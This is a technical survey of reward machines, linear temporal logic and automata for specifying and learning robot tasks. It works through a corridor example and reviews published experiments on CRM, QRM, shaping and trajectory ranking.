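# Reward machines and temporal-logic specifications for safe robot control

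## Robot tasks that depend on what has already happened

Reward machines and temporal-logic specifications are formal ways to describe robot tasks that unfold over time, such as fetching a part before going to the bench. Temporal logics express statements about sequences of events. A reward machine is a finite-state machine that takes events as input and outputs rewards as the task progresses. Engineers use both in reinforcement learning, where a robot learns by trial and error, and they also use temporal logic to compute controllers directly from a model of the robot. In both settings, the robot's sensors show only the present, but the right next move often depends on something the robot did earlier.

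### Reinforcement learning and the Markov assumption

In reinforcement learning an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP). Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, write it as a tuple ⟨S, A, r, p, γ⟩. Here S is a finite set of states, A is a finite set of actions, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and r(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step. The discount factor γ (0 < γ ≤ 1) determines how much less a reward counts when it arrives later.

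A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same state. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards from some moment on, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and the agent looks for a policy with the highest expected return. Many algorithms get there through the Q-function: q*(s, a) is the expected return of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

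q*(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ · max q*(s′, a′) ],

where the sum runs over the next states s′ and the maximum over the next actions a′. An agent that knows q* acts optimally by choosing the action with the highest value in its current state. Q-learning, in its simplest form, keeps a table of estimates of these values and corrects one entry after every step.

All of this relies on the Markov assumption that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. In 1996, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove argued in *Rewarding Behaviors* that this assumption is often inappropriate, especially for rewards, because designers frequently want to reward a course of behaviour rather than a single state.

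### A corridor with a shelf and a bench

A corridor has six cells, numbered 0 to 5. Cell 0 holds a bench, cell 4 holds a shelf, and cell 5 is a human work area. A robot starts in cell 2 and moves one cell left or right at each step. It must visit the shelf to collect a part, then visit the bench to deliver it, and never enter the work area. The episode ends when the robot delivers the part or enters the work area. The shortest successful route takes six moves, two to the right and four to the left. The task is a one-dimensional version of one that Toro Icarte and colleagues use, in which an agent carries coffee to an office without stepping on the decorations.

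Suppose the state is the robot's cell and the designer wants to give a reward of 1 for delivery. The step from cell 1 to cell 0 should then give 1 if the robot has been to the shelf and 0 otherwise. But r(s, a, s′) has only one value for that step, so a reward function over states and actions cannot express this kind of task, as *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) also notes. The robot's movements are still Markovian, and only the reward depends on history. *DeepDFA* (2026) calls this a non-Markovian reward decision process and distinguishes it from environments whose dynamics also depend on the past.

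The policy has the same problem. In cell 2 the robot must go right before it collects the part and left afterwards, but a deterministic policy based only on the current cell always picks the same direction there. If it picks right, the robot never gets back to the bench from the shelf, and if it picks left, the robot never reaches the shelf. A robot that moves left or right at random with equal probability in cells 1 to 3, and turns back at cells 0 and 4, eventually delivers the part, but it needs 28 moves on average.

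The optimal values for cell 2 show what goes wrong inside a learning algorithm. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 on delivery, they are:

| Robot in cell 2 | Move left | Move right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing collected yet | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Part collected | 0.90 | 0.73 |

The better action depends on the history. A Q-learning table with one row for cell 2 has to fit both situations, so its estimates shift toward whichever one the robot has met more often lately. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) warns more generally that when reward depends on the whole history, learning can become unstable, perform poorly or diverge, particularly with methods that estimate values.

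A designer could make the reward Markovian by giving 1 for every arrival at the shelf and 1 for every arrival at the bench, but the optimal robot would then never deliver the part. Shuttling between cells 3 and 4 earns a reward on every second move, for a return of about 4.7, while collecting the part once and delivering it earns about 1.5 and ends the episode.

The remaining option is to add the missing history to the state. According to *DeepDFA*, most research on these problems does this, constructing Markovian states that existing algorithms can use instead of developing new algorithms. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* describes one common technique, which adds a window of recently visited states. In the corridor example, no fixed-length window is always enough to show whether the robot has been to the shelf, because any number of steps may follow the visit. A single bit (collected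 or not) would be enough, and an automaton can maintain it if someone first specifies which events the automaton should respond to.

### Labels and traces

An atomic proposition is a yes-or-no fact about the present moment. The corridor example uses three: a ("the robot is at the shelf"), b ("the robot is at the bench") and h ("the robot is in the human work area"). A labelling function L maps each state to the set of propositions that are true in it. L(4) = {a}, L(0) = {b}, L(5) = {h}, and cells 1 to 3 have the empty label ∅. Three propositions allow eight labels, but only these four occur because the robot cannot be in two places at once.

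Propositions can also describe the robot's surroundings. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) gives the examples of a cup standing on a table and a safe distance between robot and human. In the corridor, L is a lookup table, but on a real robot it is often a detector that can be wrong.

A trace is the sequence of labels that a run produces. The corridor example uses one label per time step, including the start, so the successful run through cells 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 has the trace ∅, ∅, {a}, ∅, ∅, ∅, {b}. Other conventions exist, and the choice matters for any formula that refers to the "next" moment. Toro Icarte and colleagues attach a label to each step (s, a, s′), so the starting cell contributes none. Tumova and colleagues begin with a version that adds a label only when something changes, which would shorten the same trace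 to ∅, {a}, ∅, {b}, and they mention sampling at fixed intervals as an alternative.

### Writing the task in linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines atomic propositions with the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and ⇒ (implies), and adds operators for time. A formula is true or false at a position i in an infinite trace:

- X φ ("next") holds at i if φ holds at i + 1.
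- φ U ψ ("until") holds at i if ψ holds at some position j, with j ≥ i, and φ holds at every position from i up to but not including j.
- F φ ("eventually") holds at i if φ holds at i or at some later position. It abbreviates true U φ.
- G φ ("always") holds at i if φ holds at i and at every later position. It abbreviates ¬F ¬φ.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at its first position. The corridor task is

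F(a ∧ X F b) ∧ G ¬h.

F b means that the robot reaches the bench at some point, and X F b means that it does so at the next moment or later. So a ∧ X F b holds when the robot is at the shelf and will later be at the bench, and the outer F requires this to happen at some point. The X ensures that delivery comes strictly after collection. It has no effect in this corridor, but if the shelf and the bench shared a cell, a single visit would satisfy F(a ∧ F b) as both collection and delivery. G ¬h requires the robot to stay out of the work area throughout.

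Small changes to a formula can alter the task. The task formula allows the robot to visit the bench before it goes to the shelf, as long as it comes back afterward. To forbid the early visit, a designer has to add ¬b U a, "not at the bench until at the shelf". The order of the symbols also matters. G ¬h means the robot is never in the work area, while ¬G h means only that it is outside the area at least once. The two are easy to confuse. The tutorial by Tumova and colleagues gives an example formula meant to keep a robot off an epoxy floor, but the formula contains ¬G epoxy, which a robot can satisfy by being off the floor for a single moment.

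### Safety and liveness

One half of the corridor formula is a safety property and the other is a liveness property. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a property as a set of infinite sequences. In a safety property, every sequence that violates the property has a finite prefix that no continuation can make satisfy it. In a liveness property, every finite prefix has some continuation that satisfies the property.

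G ¬h is a safety property because once a trace begins ∅, ∅, {a}, {h}, nothing that follows can undo the violation. F(a ∧ X F b) is a liveness property because a robot that has moved back and forth between cells 1 and 2 for a million steps may still collect the part and deliver it. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and the corridor formula is already written in that form.

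A program that monitors the robot can therefore report a breach of G ¬h at the step when it happens. If the delivery has no deadline, the program can never report that it has failed, only that it has not happened yet. "Deliver within 20 steps" is a safety requirement, because the first 20 steps determine whether the robot has met it.

Alpern and Schneider note that safety proofs rest on an invariance argument and liveness proofs on a well-foundedness argument. The six-move solution illustrates both. The safety proof uses the set of cells 0 to 4. The robot starts inside this set and never leaves it, so long as it always turns left at cell 4. The delivery proof uses the number of moves remaining, which in cell c is 8 − c before collection and c afterwards. This number starts at 6, falls by one with every move, and cannot go below zero, so the robot must arrive.

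### The same task as an automaton

An automaton has finitely many states and moves from one to another as it reads labels. The corridor automaton has four states, and its current state is the task state, which records how far the robot has got in the task.

It starts in *nothing collected*. From there the label {a} leads to *collected* and the label {h} leads to *violated*. Any other label, including {b}, leaves it where it is, since a visit to the bench with empty hands achieves nothing. From *collected*, {b} leads to *delivered* and {h} leads to *violated*, while other labels change nothing. Neither *delivered* nor *violated* has a way out. On the successful run the automaton behaves as follows:

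| Time | Cell | Label | Task state after reading the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | ∅ | nothing collected |
| 1 | 3 | ∅ | nothing collected |
| 2 | 4 | {a} | collected |
| 3 | 3 | ∅ | collected |
| 4 | 2 | ∅ | collected |
| 5 | 1 | ∅ | collected |
| 6 | 0 | {b} | delivered |

The robot is in cell 2 at both time 0 and time 4, but the task state is different. A failing run goes through cells 2, 3, 4, 5 and has the trace ∅, ∅, {a}, {h}. The automaton is in *nothing collected* for the first two steps, then moves to *collected* and then to *violated*. The run fails even though the robot has the part.

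The automaton and the formula agree only because the episode ends at delivery. LTL formulas apply to infinite traces, so G ¬h still constrains the robot after delivery. If the robot kept working, *delivered* could not be final, because a later step into cell 5 would break the rule. Alpern and Schneider turn a terminating run into an infinite sequence by repeating its last state forever. Under that convention, a successful episode ends {b}, {b}, {b}, … and satisfies the whole formula. A designer can also use ¬h U (a ∧ X(¬h U b)), which requires the robot to stay out of the work area only until it has delivered.

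Automata differ in how they accept a trace. A finite automaton reads a finite trace and accepts if it finishes in an accepting state, which in the corridor is *delivered*. This is enough for any task that the robot can complete in a finite number of steps. An endless task has no last label, so it needs another rule. A Büchi automaton reads an infinite trace and accepts if some run on that trace visits an accepting state infinitely often. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot that must keep visiting two offices forever, G F O₁ ∧ G F O₂. Their automaton has three states and returns to its accepting state each time the robot has visited both offices again. If the robot stops visiting either office for good, the automaton no longer returns to that state and rejects the trace. An algorithm can translate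 any LTL formula into a Büchi automaton. The automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, although Tumova and colleagues report that in practice it is usually much smaller than this worst case.

### From program verification to robots

Temporal logic entered computer science as a way to prove programs correct. Pnueli's *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977) covers, among other programs, operating systems, which are not supposed to halt and so have no final output to check. Pnueli reduced correctness to two notions. Invariance means that a property holds throughout every execution, and eventuality means that one situation always eventually leads to another, as when a system grants every request. In LTL these are the patterns G φ and G(φ ⇒ F ψ). He modeled a system as a set of states with a transition relation. This model was general enough for him to list robot-driving programs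 among its possible applications, though all his examples concern software.

Some three decades later, roboticists took up the idea in earnest for synthesis, which means computing a controller from the specification instead of checking one afterwards. In the basic procedure described by Tumova and colleagues, a program translates the LTL formula into a Büchi automaton and combines it with a finite map of the robot's possible moves. It then searches the combined graph for a path that leads into a loop through an accepting state. The resulting controller carries out the actions along the path and then repeats those in the loop. If there is no such loop, no controller can satisfy the formula. The early work that Tumova and colleagues cite includes Kloetzer and Belta in 2008, on finding winning strategies when the outcome of an action is uncertain, and Kress-Gazit and colleagues in 2009, on a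 fragment of LTL that avoids the computationally intensive Büchi construction.

Unlike reinforcement learning, this kind of synthesis needs a model of how the robot moves. In 1996, Bacchus and his co-authors attached rewards to temporal-logic formulas and gave an algorithm for converting the result into an ordinary MDP, but the algorithm required a known decision process. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues introduced reward machines in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A reward machine is an automaton that gives the learner access to the structure of its reward function.

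Much of the current interest comes from the spread of neural networks in robot control. Manganaris and colleagues note that learned policies are hard to interpret and generalise poorly to unfamiliar settings. Reward functions and demonstrations, the usual ways to tell a robot what to do, provide no guarantees and cannot concisely define tasks that extend over time. A formula or an automaton can define such tasks concisely, and an engineer can check a robot's behaviour against it. But the check covers only what the specification contains. For example, F(a ∧ X F b) ∧ G ¬h does not limit how long the robot takes or how fast it approaches the shelf, which is right beside the people in cell 5.

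## How a reward machine gives a robot memory and reward

The corridor automaton records whether the robot has collected its part. A designer turns it into a reward machine by attaching a reward to each transition. In the basic version, which Toro Icarte and colleagues call a simple reward machine, the machine is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩ over a set of atomic propositions:

- U is a finite set of machine states, and u₀ is the state in U where every episode starts.
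- F is a set of terminal states outside U. Reaching one ends the episode, and F is empty if the task has no end.
- δᵤ(u, σ) is the state that follows u when the machine reads the label σ.
- δᵣ(u, σ) is the reward for that transition.

For the corridor, U contains the states *nothing collected* and *collected*, and F contains *delivered* and *violated*. The transitions are the same as the automaton's. The reward δᵣ is 1 when the machine reads {b} in *collected* and 0 otherwise. This reward depends on history, so a function over cells and moves could not express it.

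In the general form of the machine, each state outputs a reward function r(s, a, s′) instead of a number, so the reward can also depend on details such as how hard the robot drives its motors. Because U is finite, a machine can distinguish histories only by patterns that a regular expression can describe. It can reward the third delivery, but it cannot check that the number of deliveries equals the number of collections when both can grow without limit. In *Lecture 2*, a set of course slides on reward machines, Alechina and Logan list extensions with a stack or counters that remove this restriction.

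### One step of control

Suppose the robot is in cell 1 with the part on board. The machine is in *collected*, and the policy, given the cell and the machine state, picks left. The robot moves and observes cell 0. The labelling function maps this observation to {b}, the machine moves to *delivered*, and δᵣ gives a reward of 1. The learning algorithm uses that reward to correct its estimate for moving left from cell 1 in *collected*. The episode then ends, whereas after any earlier step the policy would choose the next action from the new cell and machine state.

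After training, the robot no longer needs the rewards. It still needs the labelling function and the transitions to track the machine state, which the policy takes as an input. Without them, the robot in cell 2 would again be unable to determine which direction to take.

### Why the reward is Markovian on product states

The pair ⟨s, u⟩ of environment state and machine state is the product state. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that an MDP with a reward machine attached is itself an ordinary MDP over these pairs. Until the machine reaches a terminal state, the transition probabilities are

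p′(⟨s′, u′⟩ | ⟨s, u⟩, a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise,

and the reward is δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)). In the corridor, L(s, a, s′) is simply the label of the cell that the robot enters. These expressions contain the current pair, the action and the next cell, and nothing from earlier in the run. The reward is therefore Markovian on product states, although it is not Markovian on cells. Any policy earns the same expected return in both versions of the problem, so an algorithm that finds optimal policies for MDPs also finds them for tasks with a reward machine.

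The two optimal values for cell 2 now belong to separate product states. With γ = 0.9 they are 0.9⁵ = 0.59 before collection, when delivery takes six moves, and 0.9 afterwards, when it takes two. The values for all the non-terminal product states that the robot can reach are:

| Cell | Nothing collected | Collected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (bench) | 0.48 | – |
| 1 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
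| 4 (shelf) | – | 0.73 |

The values rise toward the shelf before collection and toward the bench afterwards. A robot that always moves to the neighbouring cell with the higher value turns round as soon as the machine changes state.

The product is larger than the original problem. Six cells and four machine states make 24 pairs, although the robot can reach only ten of them. The product can be much larger when a program compiles the machine from a formula. Alechina and Logan note that for LTLf, the variant of LTL for finite traces, the machine's size can be doubly exponential in the size of the formula, and the product grows with it.

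### Learning from moves the robot made in another task state

Ordinary Q-learning works on product states, but it makes poor use of the robot's experience. If the robot moves from cell 1 to the bench empty-handed, the algorithm records that the move earned no reward, but not what the same move would earn if the robot were carrying the part.

The machine contains enough information to work that out. Had it been in *collected*, the robot would still have ended up in cell 0, the label would still have been {b}, and the reward would have been 1. Counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), an algorithm by Toro Icarte and colleagues, repeats this calculation for every machine state after every move. From one real transition (s, a, s′) it gives the learner the experience

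⟨s, ū, a, δᵣ(ū, L(s, a, s′)), s′, δᵤ(ū, L(s, a, s′))⟩

for each ū in U. Take a Q-table that starts at zero and a learning rate of 0.5, so that each update moves an estimate halfway to its target. The first empty-handed arrival at the bench raises the estimate for moving left from cell 1 in *collected* to 0.5. The next empty-handed step from cell 2 to cell 1 raises the corresponding estimate for cell 2 to 0.225. The robot is learning the way from shelf to bench before it has found the shelf.

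Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), the algorithm from the original 2018 paper, applies the same idea with a separate Q-function for each machine state. After every move it updates all of them:

q_u(s, a) ← δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)) + γ · max q_u′(s′, a′), where u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)).

The arrow means the estimate moves part of the way toward the value on the right. Toro Icarte and colleagues proved in the supplement to that paper that each of these updates is an ordinary Q-learning update on the product MDP. When the Q-values are stored in tables, QRM and CRM are identical, and both converge to an optimal policy as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. With neural networks, that guarantee no longer holds, and the two algorithms differ in practice because QRM trains one network per machine state, while CRM trains a single network that takes the machine state as an input.

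CRM's replay is valid only if the robot moves the same way in every state of the reward machine. A robot that brakes more slowly when carrying a part violates this condition unless the environment state s includes the load. But once s includes the load, moves made without a part are no longer evidence about moves made with one, so CRM can reuse less experience across machine states.

### Adding rewards without changing the best policy

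CRM does not help a robot that never stumbles on a rewarding transition in the first place. Potential-based reward shaping adds smaller rewards along the way. The designer assigns a potential Φ to every product state x and replaces the reward r for a step from x to x′ with

r + γΦ(x′) − Φ(x).

Over an episode, the added terms cancel in pairs. If all terminal states have potential zero, only −Φ(x₀) remains, where x₀ is the starting state. Every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount, so the optimal policies stay the same. Ng and colleagues published this result in 1999.

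Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the potentials from the machine alone. They treat it as a small MDP in which the agent can produce any label at will, find the optimal value of each machine state, and set Φ to minus that value. The method works only for simple reward machines, because it ignores the environment. In the corridor, the potentials are −0.9 for *nothing collected*, −1 for *collected* and 0 for the two terminal states, and the rewards become:

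| Transition | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in *nothing collected* | 0 | 0.09 |
| *Nothing collected* to *collected* | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in *collected* | 0 | 0.10 |
| *Collected* to *delivered* | 1 | 2 |
| *Collected* to *violated* | 0 | 1 |

The six-move delivery now has a return of 1.49 instead of 0.59. Walking straight through the shelf cell into the work area and wandering between cells 1 and 2 forever each have a return of 0.90 instead of 0. All three returns rose by exactly 0.9, so delivery is still the best option.

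The last row of the table is still a problem. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that this scheme gives a positive reward for reaching a forbidden terminal state, because good and bad terminal states must have the same potential. In their office example, the reward for breaking a decoration is 0.9 or 1.0. This doesn't change the optimal policy, but it can mislead a robot that is still learning. Suppose the Q-table starts at zero and the robot has tried each move from the shelf once after collecting. Entering the work area gave an immediate reward of 1 and turning back gave 0.1, so the robot will favour the work area until the value of delivery has spread back from the bench.

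### Experiments in gridworlds and on a simulated runner

The 2018 experiments covered two discrete domains and one continuous one. In the continuous domain, Toro Icarte and colleagues found that QRM with neural networks learned better policies faster than hierarchical methods. Their later paper, *Reward Machines*, gives a fuller comparison of CRM with ordinary learning on product states and with a hierarchical method, HRM. HRM trains a separate policy for each transition of the machine and a higher-level policy that chooses among them.

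In a gridworld office, agents learned four delivery and patrol tasks in rotation, over 60 independent runs. CRM quickly learned to solve all four optimally and far outperformed ordinary Q-learning. HRM learned faster at first but settled on worse policies. Its policy for fetching coffee always headed for the nearest coffee station, even when a more distant one would have made the trip shorter overall. Q-learning fell further behind in a Minecraft-like world with ten crafting tasks, where Toro Icarte and colleagues describe Q-learning alone as hopeless.

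Another experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints. The robot had to run back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 time steps, and the reward machine gave a reward of 1,000 for each lap. Over 20 runs, the robot averaged nine laps per episode with CRM and around six with HRM. With HRM, it ran at full speed until it reached each point and then needed several steps to brake, whereas with CRM it learned to slow down in advance. Ordinary learning on product states, using an algorithm for continuous actions called DDPG, did no better than a random policy even after 30 million steps and more than three days of computation.

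A second HalfCheetah task was designed to be hard for CRM. The robot had to run past a series of markers and received a reward only at the last one, so there was no rewarding transition to replay until the robot physically reached it. HRM learned to get there in under 90 steps. CRM got there in 120 steps in some runs but was unreliable.

CRM needs less experience than ordinary Q-learning but more computation. Learning the ten crafting tasks together took 49 minutes with CRM and 1.3 minutes with Q-learning. The extra computation may be worthwhile for a physical robot, whose movements are slow and cause wear. Shaping helped Q-learning and CRM in the gridworlds, but it made every method worse in a continuous world of moving balls when the agent learned several tasks together. All of these experiments were simulations in which the event detectors never made a mistake.

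### Stacking blocks from camera images

In 2021, Camacho, Varley and colleagues applied reward machines to a simulated robot arm that worked from overhead colour images (*Reward Machines for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation*). They used deep Q-learning (DQN), which replaces the Q-table with a neural network. Their network estimated, for every pixel in an image, the value of picking up or placing a block there.

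The team built each machine from demonstrations. Hard-coded detectors detected facts such as "red block in hand". Each combination of facts that appeared in a demonstration became a machine state, and combinations that followed one another became transitions. These machines have no memory, because their state is always the current combination of facts. The tasks did not need memory, because an image with two blocks on the table, for example, already shows that the gripper is empty. The experiment therefore tested whether an explicit task state helps a network even when the image contains the same information.

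Camacho and colleagues shaped the reward with the potential γᵈ, where d is the number of machine transitions left before the goal. A step from distance d to distance d′ gives a shaping reward of γ · γᵈ′ − γᵈ, which is zero when the arm makes progress and negative when it stalls or goes backward. If the arm can always advance in a single action, the optimal value of every state is zero. They argue that target values near zero make deep networks more stable to train.

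The simplest task was to stack one red block on another. The arm should pick when it sees two blocks on the table and place when it sees one. DQN with shaping but no task state often failed to tell these situations apart. With γ = 0.7, the highest Q-values for each type of action were:

| | Two blocks on table: pick | Two blocks on table: place | One in hand: pick | One in hand: place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
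| Optimal | 0 | −0.147 | −0.21 | 0 |
| Shaping and task state | −0.021 | −0.152 | −0.355 | −0.061 |
| Shaping only | −0.073 | −0.090 | −0.150 | −0.112 |

With two blocks on the table, the gap between the right and the wrong action was 0.131 with the task state and only 0.017 without it, so a small error in the estimates could reverse the choice. Camacho and colleagues trace the failure to the training data. The network learned from successful demonstrations that both picking and placing on red pixels were worth about zero. Correcting this would have required examples of two picks in a row, which were rare.

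In further tests, DQN with shaping learned the task without any task state if one block was larger than the other, or if the simulator changed the blocks' colour whenever the gripper held one. It still struggled with a green and a red block of similar size.

The longest task was to place three coloured blocks in their designated bins. With both shaping and task state, the arm reached a good policy in 2,000 training steps. With shaping alone, it took five times as many steps (10,000) to reach an acceptable success rate, although the figure in the paper's abstract is sixfold. With the task state alone, it never learned a good policy.

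Some of this advantage came from the detectors, which gave the network facts about the scene that it would otherwise have had to extract from pixels. Camacho, Varley and colleagues (2020) argued in an earlier version of the work, *Disentangled Planning and Control in Vision Based Robotics via Reward Machines*, that building a machine is often easier than getting a policy to learn such tasks without one. The 2021 experiments cannot settle whether this is true, because they count training steps and not engineering hours. They also don't explain why shaping was so useful here but harmful in the world of moving balls. The potentials differed, with Toro Icarte's version giving small positive rewards for standing still and Camacho's giving negative ones, but neither paper compares the two.

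### Ranking trajectories instead of assigning rewards

Someone still has to choose a reward machine's reward values, and a bad choice can lead to behavior like that of the corridor robot, which shuttles back and forth at the shelf. *RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) uses the automaton only to rank trajectories, then learns a reward function from the rankings. This method adapts reinforcement learning from human feedback by replacing the human judge with the automaton.

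The robot first generates trajectories with a random policy. Each one receives the score

w_s · N − w_d · d,

where N is the number of subgoals completed in the right order and d is the distance from the trajectory's last position to the next subgoal. The weight w_s is much larger than w_d, so completed subgoals count first and distance mostly breaks ties. With weights of 10 and 1, a corridor robot that visits the shelf and stops in cell 1 scores 9, and one that stops in cell 3 without reaching the shelf scores −1.

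A reward model then learns a reward for each action in each product state. For every pair of trajectories, training minimises

max(0, m − (R̂(preferred) − R̂(other))),

where R̂ is the discounted sum of learned rewards along a trajectory and m is a margin. The loss is zero once the preferred trajectory leads by at least m. Finally, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm optimises the policy for the learned reward. The static variant goes through these stages once. The dynamic variant repeats them with trajectories from the improved policy.

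Only the order of the scores matters, so weights of 100 and 1 would rank the corridor trajectories the same way. That makes RLAF less sensitive to hand-picked numbers than a reward machine, though a designer still has to choose the weights and a measure of distance. The score also has no term for breaking a rule, so a designer who wanted RLAF to respect G ¬h would have to add one. Without it, a robot that collects the part and then walks into the work area ends five cells from the bench and scores 5, well above the robot that collected nothing without harming anyone.

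Alinejad and colleagues tested RLAF on four gridworlds, an energy-limited car on hilly terrain and a simulated warehouse robot with a 12-dimensional state. They measured reward per cumulative training step. The dynamic variant performed best in two gridworlds. In the other two, both variants were competitive and often beat the alternatives. On the car and warehouse tasks, both variants outperformed every baseline, including a reward machine and a hand-written reward function.

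The comparison with reward machines is weaker than it looks. In the main text, the reward-machine baseline received +1 for progress and −0.1 per step, but the appendix lists +5 for a subgoal, +10 for finishing and −1 for a subgoal out of order. The update rule in the appendix is ordinary Q-learning on product states, without the counterfactual experience that made a large difference in Toro Icarte's experiments.

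RLAF can also score a trajectory by adding up the values of its automaton transitions, which come from a teacher agent trained in a simpler environment. In a 7×7 dungeon game, Alinejad and colleagues found that scores for 200 trajectories had a correlation of 0.87 with reward and 0.92 with the number of subgoals completed. When they let the agent continue from the end of each of 200 partial trajectories, it finished the task 94% of the time after high-scoring ones and 73% after low-scoring ones.

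The paper also proves that the learned policy is close to optimal, but the theorem relies heavily on the assumption that the learned return is numerically close to the true return on most trajectories. A low ranking loss does not ensure this. Once the loss is zero, doubling every learned reward doubles every return but leaves the loss at zero. The size of the returns matters when outcomes are uncertain, because the robot has to weigh a likely modest result against an unlikely good one.

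### Wrong specifications and finite penalties

Learning algorithms optimise whatever the machine rewards. In the corridor, the state *collected* records only that the robot has been in cell 4. If the part falls off in cell 3, the machine still gives a reward of 1 at the bench, so a robot trained on this machine has no incentive to grip the part. Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that a designer may neglect to penalise unwanted side effects and that reward machines do not, in general, solve this problem.

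Even when the specification is right, a penalty for breaking it only sets a price. Suppose the corridor robot can leave the shelf in two ways. A careful turn takes two moves and always works. A quick turn takes one move, but with probability 0.01 the robot rolls into the work area, which costs a penalty c. From cell 2, the careful route is worth 0.9⁶ = 0.531, and the quick one is worth

0.99 × 0.9⁵ − 0.01 × 0.9² × c = 0.585 − 0.0081c.

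With a penalty of 5, the quick turn is optimal, so the robot enters the work area on one trip in a hundred to save one move. The careful turn becomes optimal once the penalty c exceeds about 6.6. If the quick turn fails only once in a thousand trips, the threshold is about 72. A designer who wants to rule out the quick turn therefore has to know how often it fails, and in reinforcement learning the designer usually does not know this in advance.

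Alechina and Logan use a penalty of −∞ and state that an optimal policy for a machine with this penalty satisfies its LTLf formula whenever possible. In this example, an infinite penalty makes the careful turn optimal however rarely the quick one fails. If the robot had only the quick turn, it would never go to the shelf, since every trip would risk an infinite loss. But a neural network cannot represent −∞, so an engineer training one has to use a finite penalty, and the trade-off between speed and risk returns.

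No penalty, however large, protects people while the robot is exploring. In the office experiments, agents chose a random action 10% of the time. A corridor robot that did the same would step into the work area on 5% of its turns at the shelf, even if all its value estimates were correct. To prevent this, an engineer has to add a shield that blocks the move before the robot makes it.

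## Tasks without an end and tasks with deadlines

The corridor robot finishes when it delivers its part. A patrolling robot never finishes, so its reward machine has no final transition to reward. A robot with a deadline can finish, but its task state has to track time as well as events.

### Automata for endless tasks

Suppose the corridor robot must go on fetching and delivering parts forever without entering the work area:

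G F(a ∧ X F b) ∧ G ¬h.

The Büchi automaton for this formula differs only slightly from the one for a single delivery. *Delivered* becomes an accepting state that the automaton can leave, and from there it waits for the next {a}. The robot satisfies the formula if it brings the automaton back to *delivered* infinitely often. A round trip between bench and shelf takes eight moves, so the best possible patrol reaches *delivered* every eight steps.

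This automaton is deterministic, meaning that the current state and the label determine the next state. Some formulas, such as F G y ("eventually reach the yellow zone and stay there"), have no deterministic Büchi automaton. A deterministic automaton would have to recognise the moment after which the robot never leaves the zone, and no label indicates when that is. A nondeterministic automaton can guess the moment and accepts if some guess is right, but a robot has to act before it is clear which guess is right.

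A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA) limits the guessing to a choice the robot's policy can make. Its states are split into two parts, and the second part is deterministic, contains all the accepting states and has no way back to the first. The automaton moves from the first part to the second by a jump, which reads no label. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) gives the automaton for F G y. It starts in a waiting state and can jump at any time to an accepting state, where it stays as long as every label contains y. The first label without y sends it to a dead end. In the product with the environment, the jump is an extra action that changes the task state without moving the robot. The robot can delay the jump without harm, but if it jumps before it can hold its position in the zone, it fails permanently.

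Programs translate any LTL formula into an LDBA. In Sickert and colleagues' 2016 construction, the first part of the automaton tracks what remains of the formula after each label. When the automaton jumps to the second part, it guesses which "always" subformulas will hold from then on, and the second part checks the guess. What remains of the formula is a Boolean combination of its subformulas. With n subformulas there can be 2^(2ⁿ) combinations, or about four billion for n = 5, so the automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, whereas an ordinary Büchi automaton is at most exponential. Automata for real tasks can be far smaller. Those for three patrol tasks in Shah's *Learning to Solve Long-Horizon Tasks with Formal Logic and Structured Feedback* (2026) had three, five and eight states.

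### Turning acceptance into reward

The first attempt to use LTL as an objective for learning without a model used a different automaton, the Rabin automaton. It accepts a run if, for at least one of its pairs of state sets, the run visits the first set only finitely often and the second infinitely often. According to *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023), Sadigh and colleagues translated formulas into Rabin automata and attached rewards to them in 2014, and Hahn and colleagues found counterexamples to the translation in 2019.

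A reward based on one Rabin pair at a time can favour the wrong action. Suppose one action sends the robot with equal probability into either of two loops, and each loop satisfies a different pair. This action always satisfies the specification. Another action leads to the first loop with probability 0.6 and to a dead end otherwise. A reward for the first pair alone favours the second action, because it satisfies that pair with probability 0.6 rather than 0.5. This conflict cannot arise with a Büchi automaton, which has a single set of accepting states.

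Even with a Büchi automaton, giving a reward of 1 for each accepting state and discounting as usual can make a robot take needless risks. In an example by Voloshin and colleagues, a safe action leads to a loop that accepts at every second step. A risky action leads with probability α to a loop that accepts at every step, and otherwise to a dead end. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.6, the safe action has a value of about 50 and the risky one 60, so a robot that maximizes discounted reward fails 40% of the time when it could always succeed. The risky action has the higher value whenever α exceeds 1/(1 + γ). Voloshin and colleagues put the threshold at one half for every γ, which is exact only as γ approaches 1, but they are right that for any positive γ there is some α at which the robot takes the needless risk.

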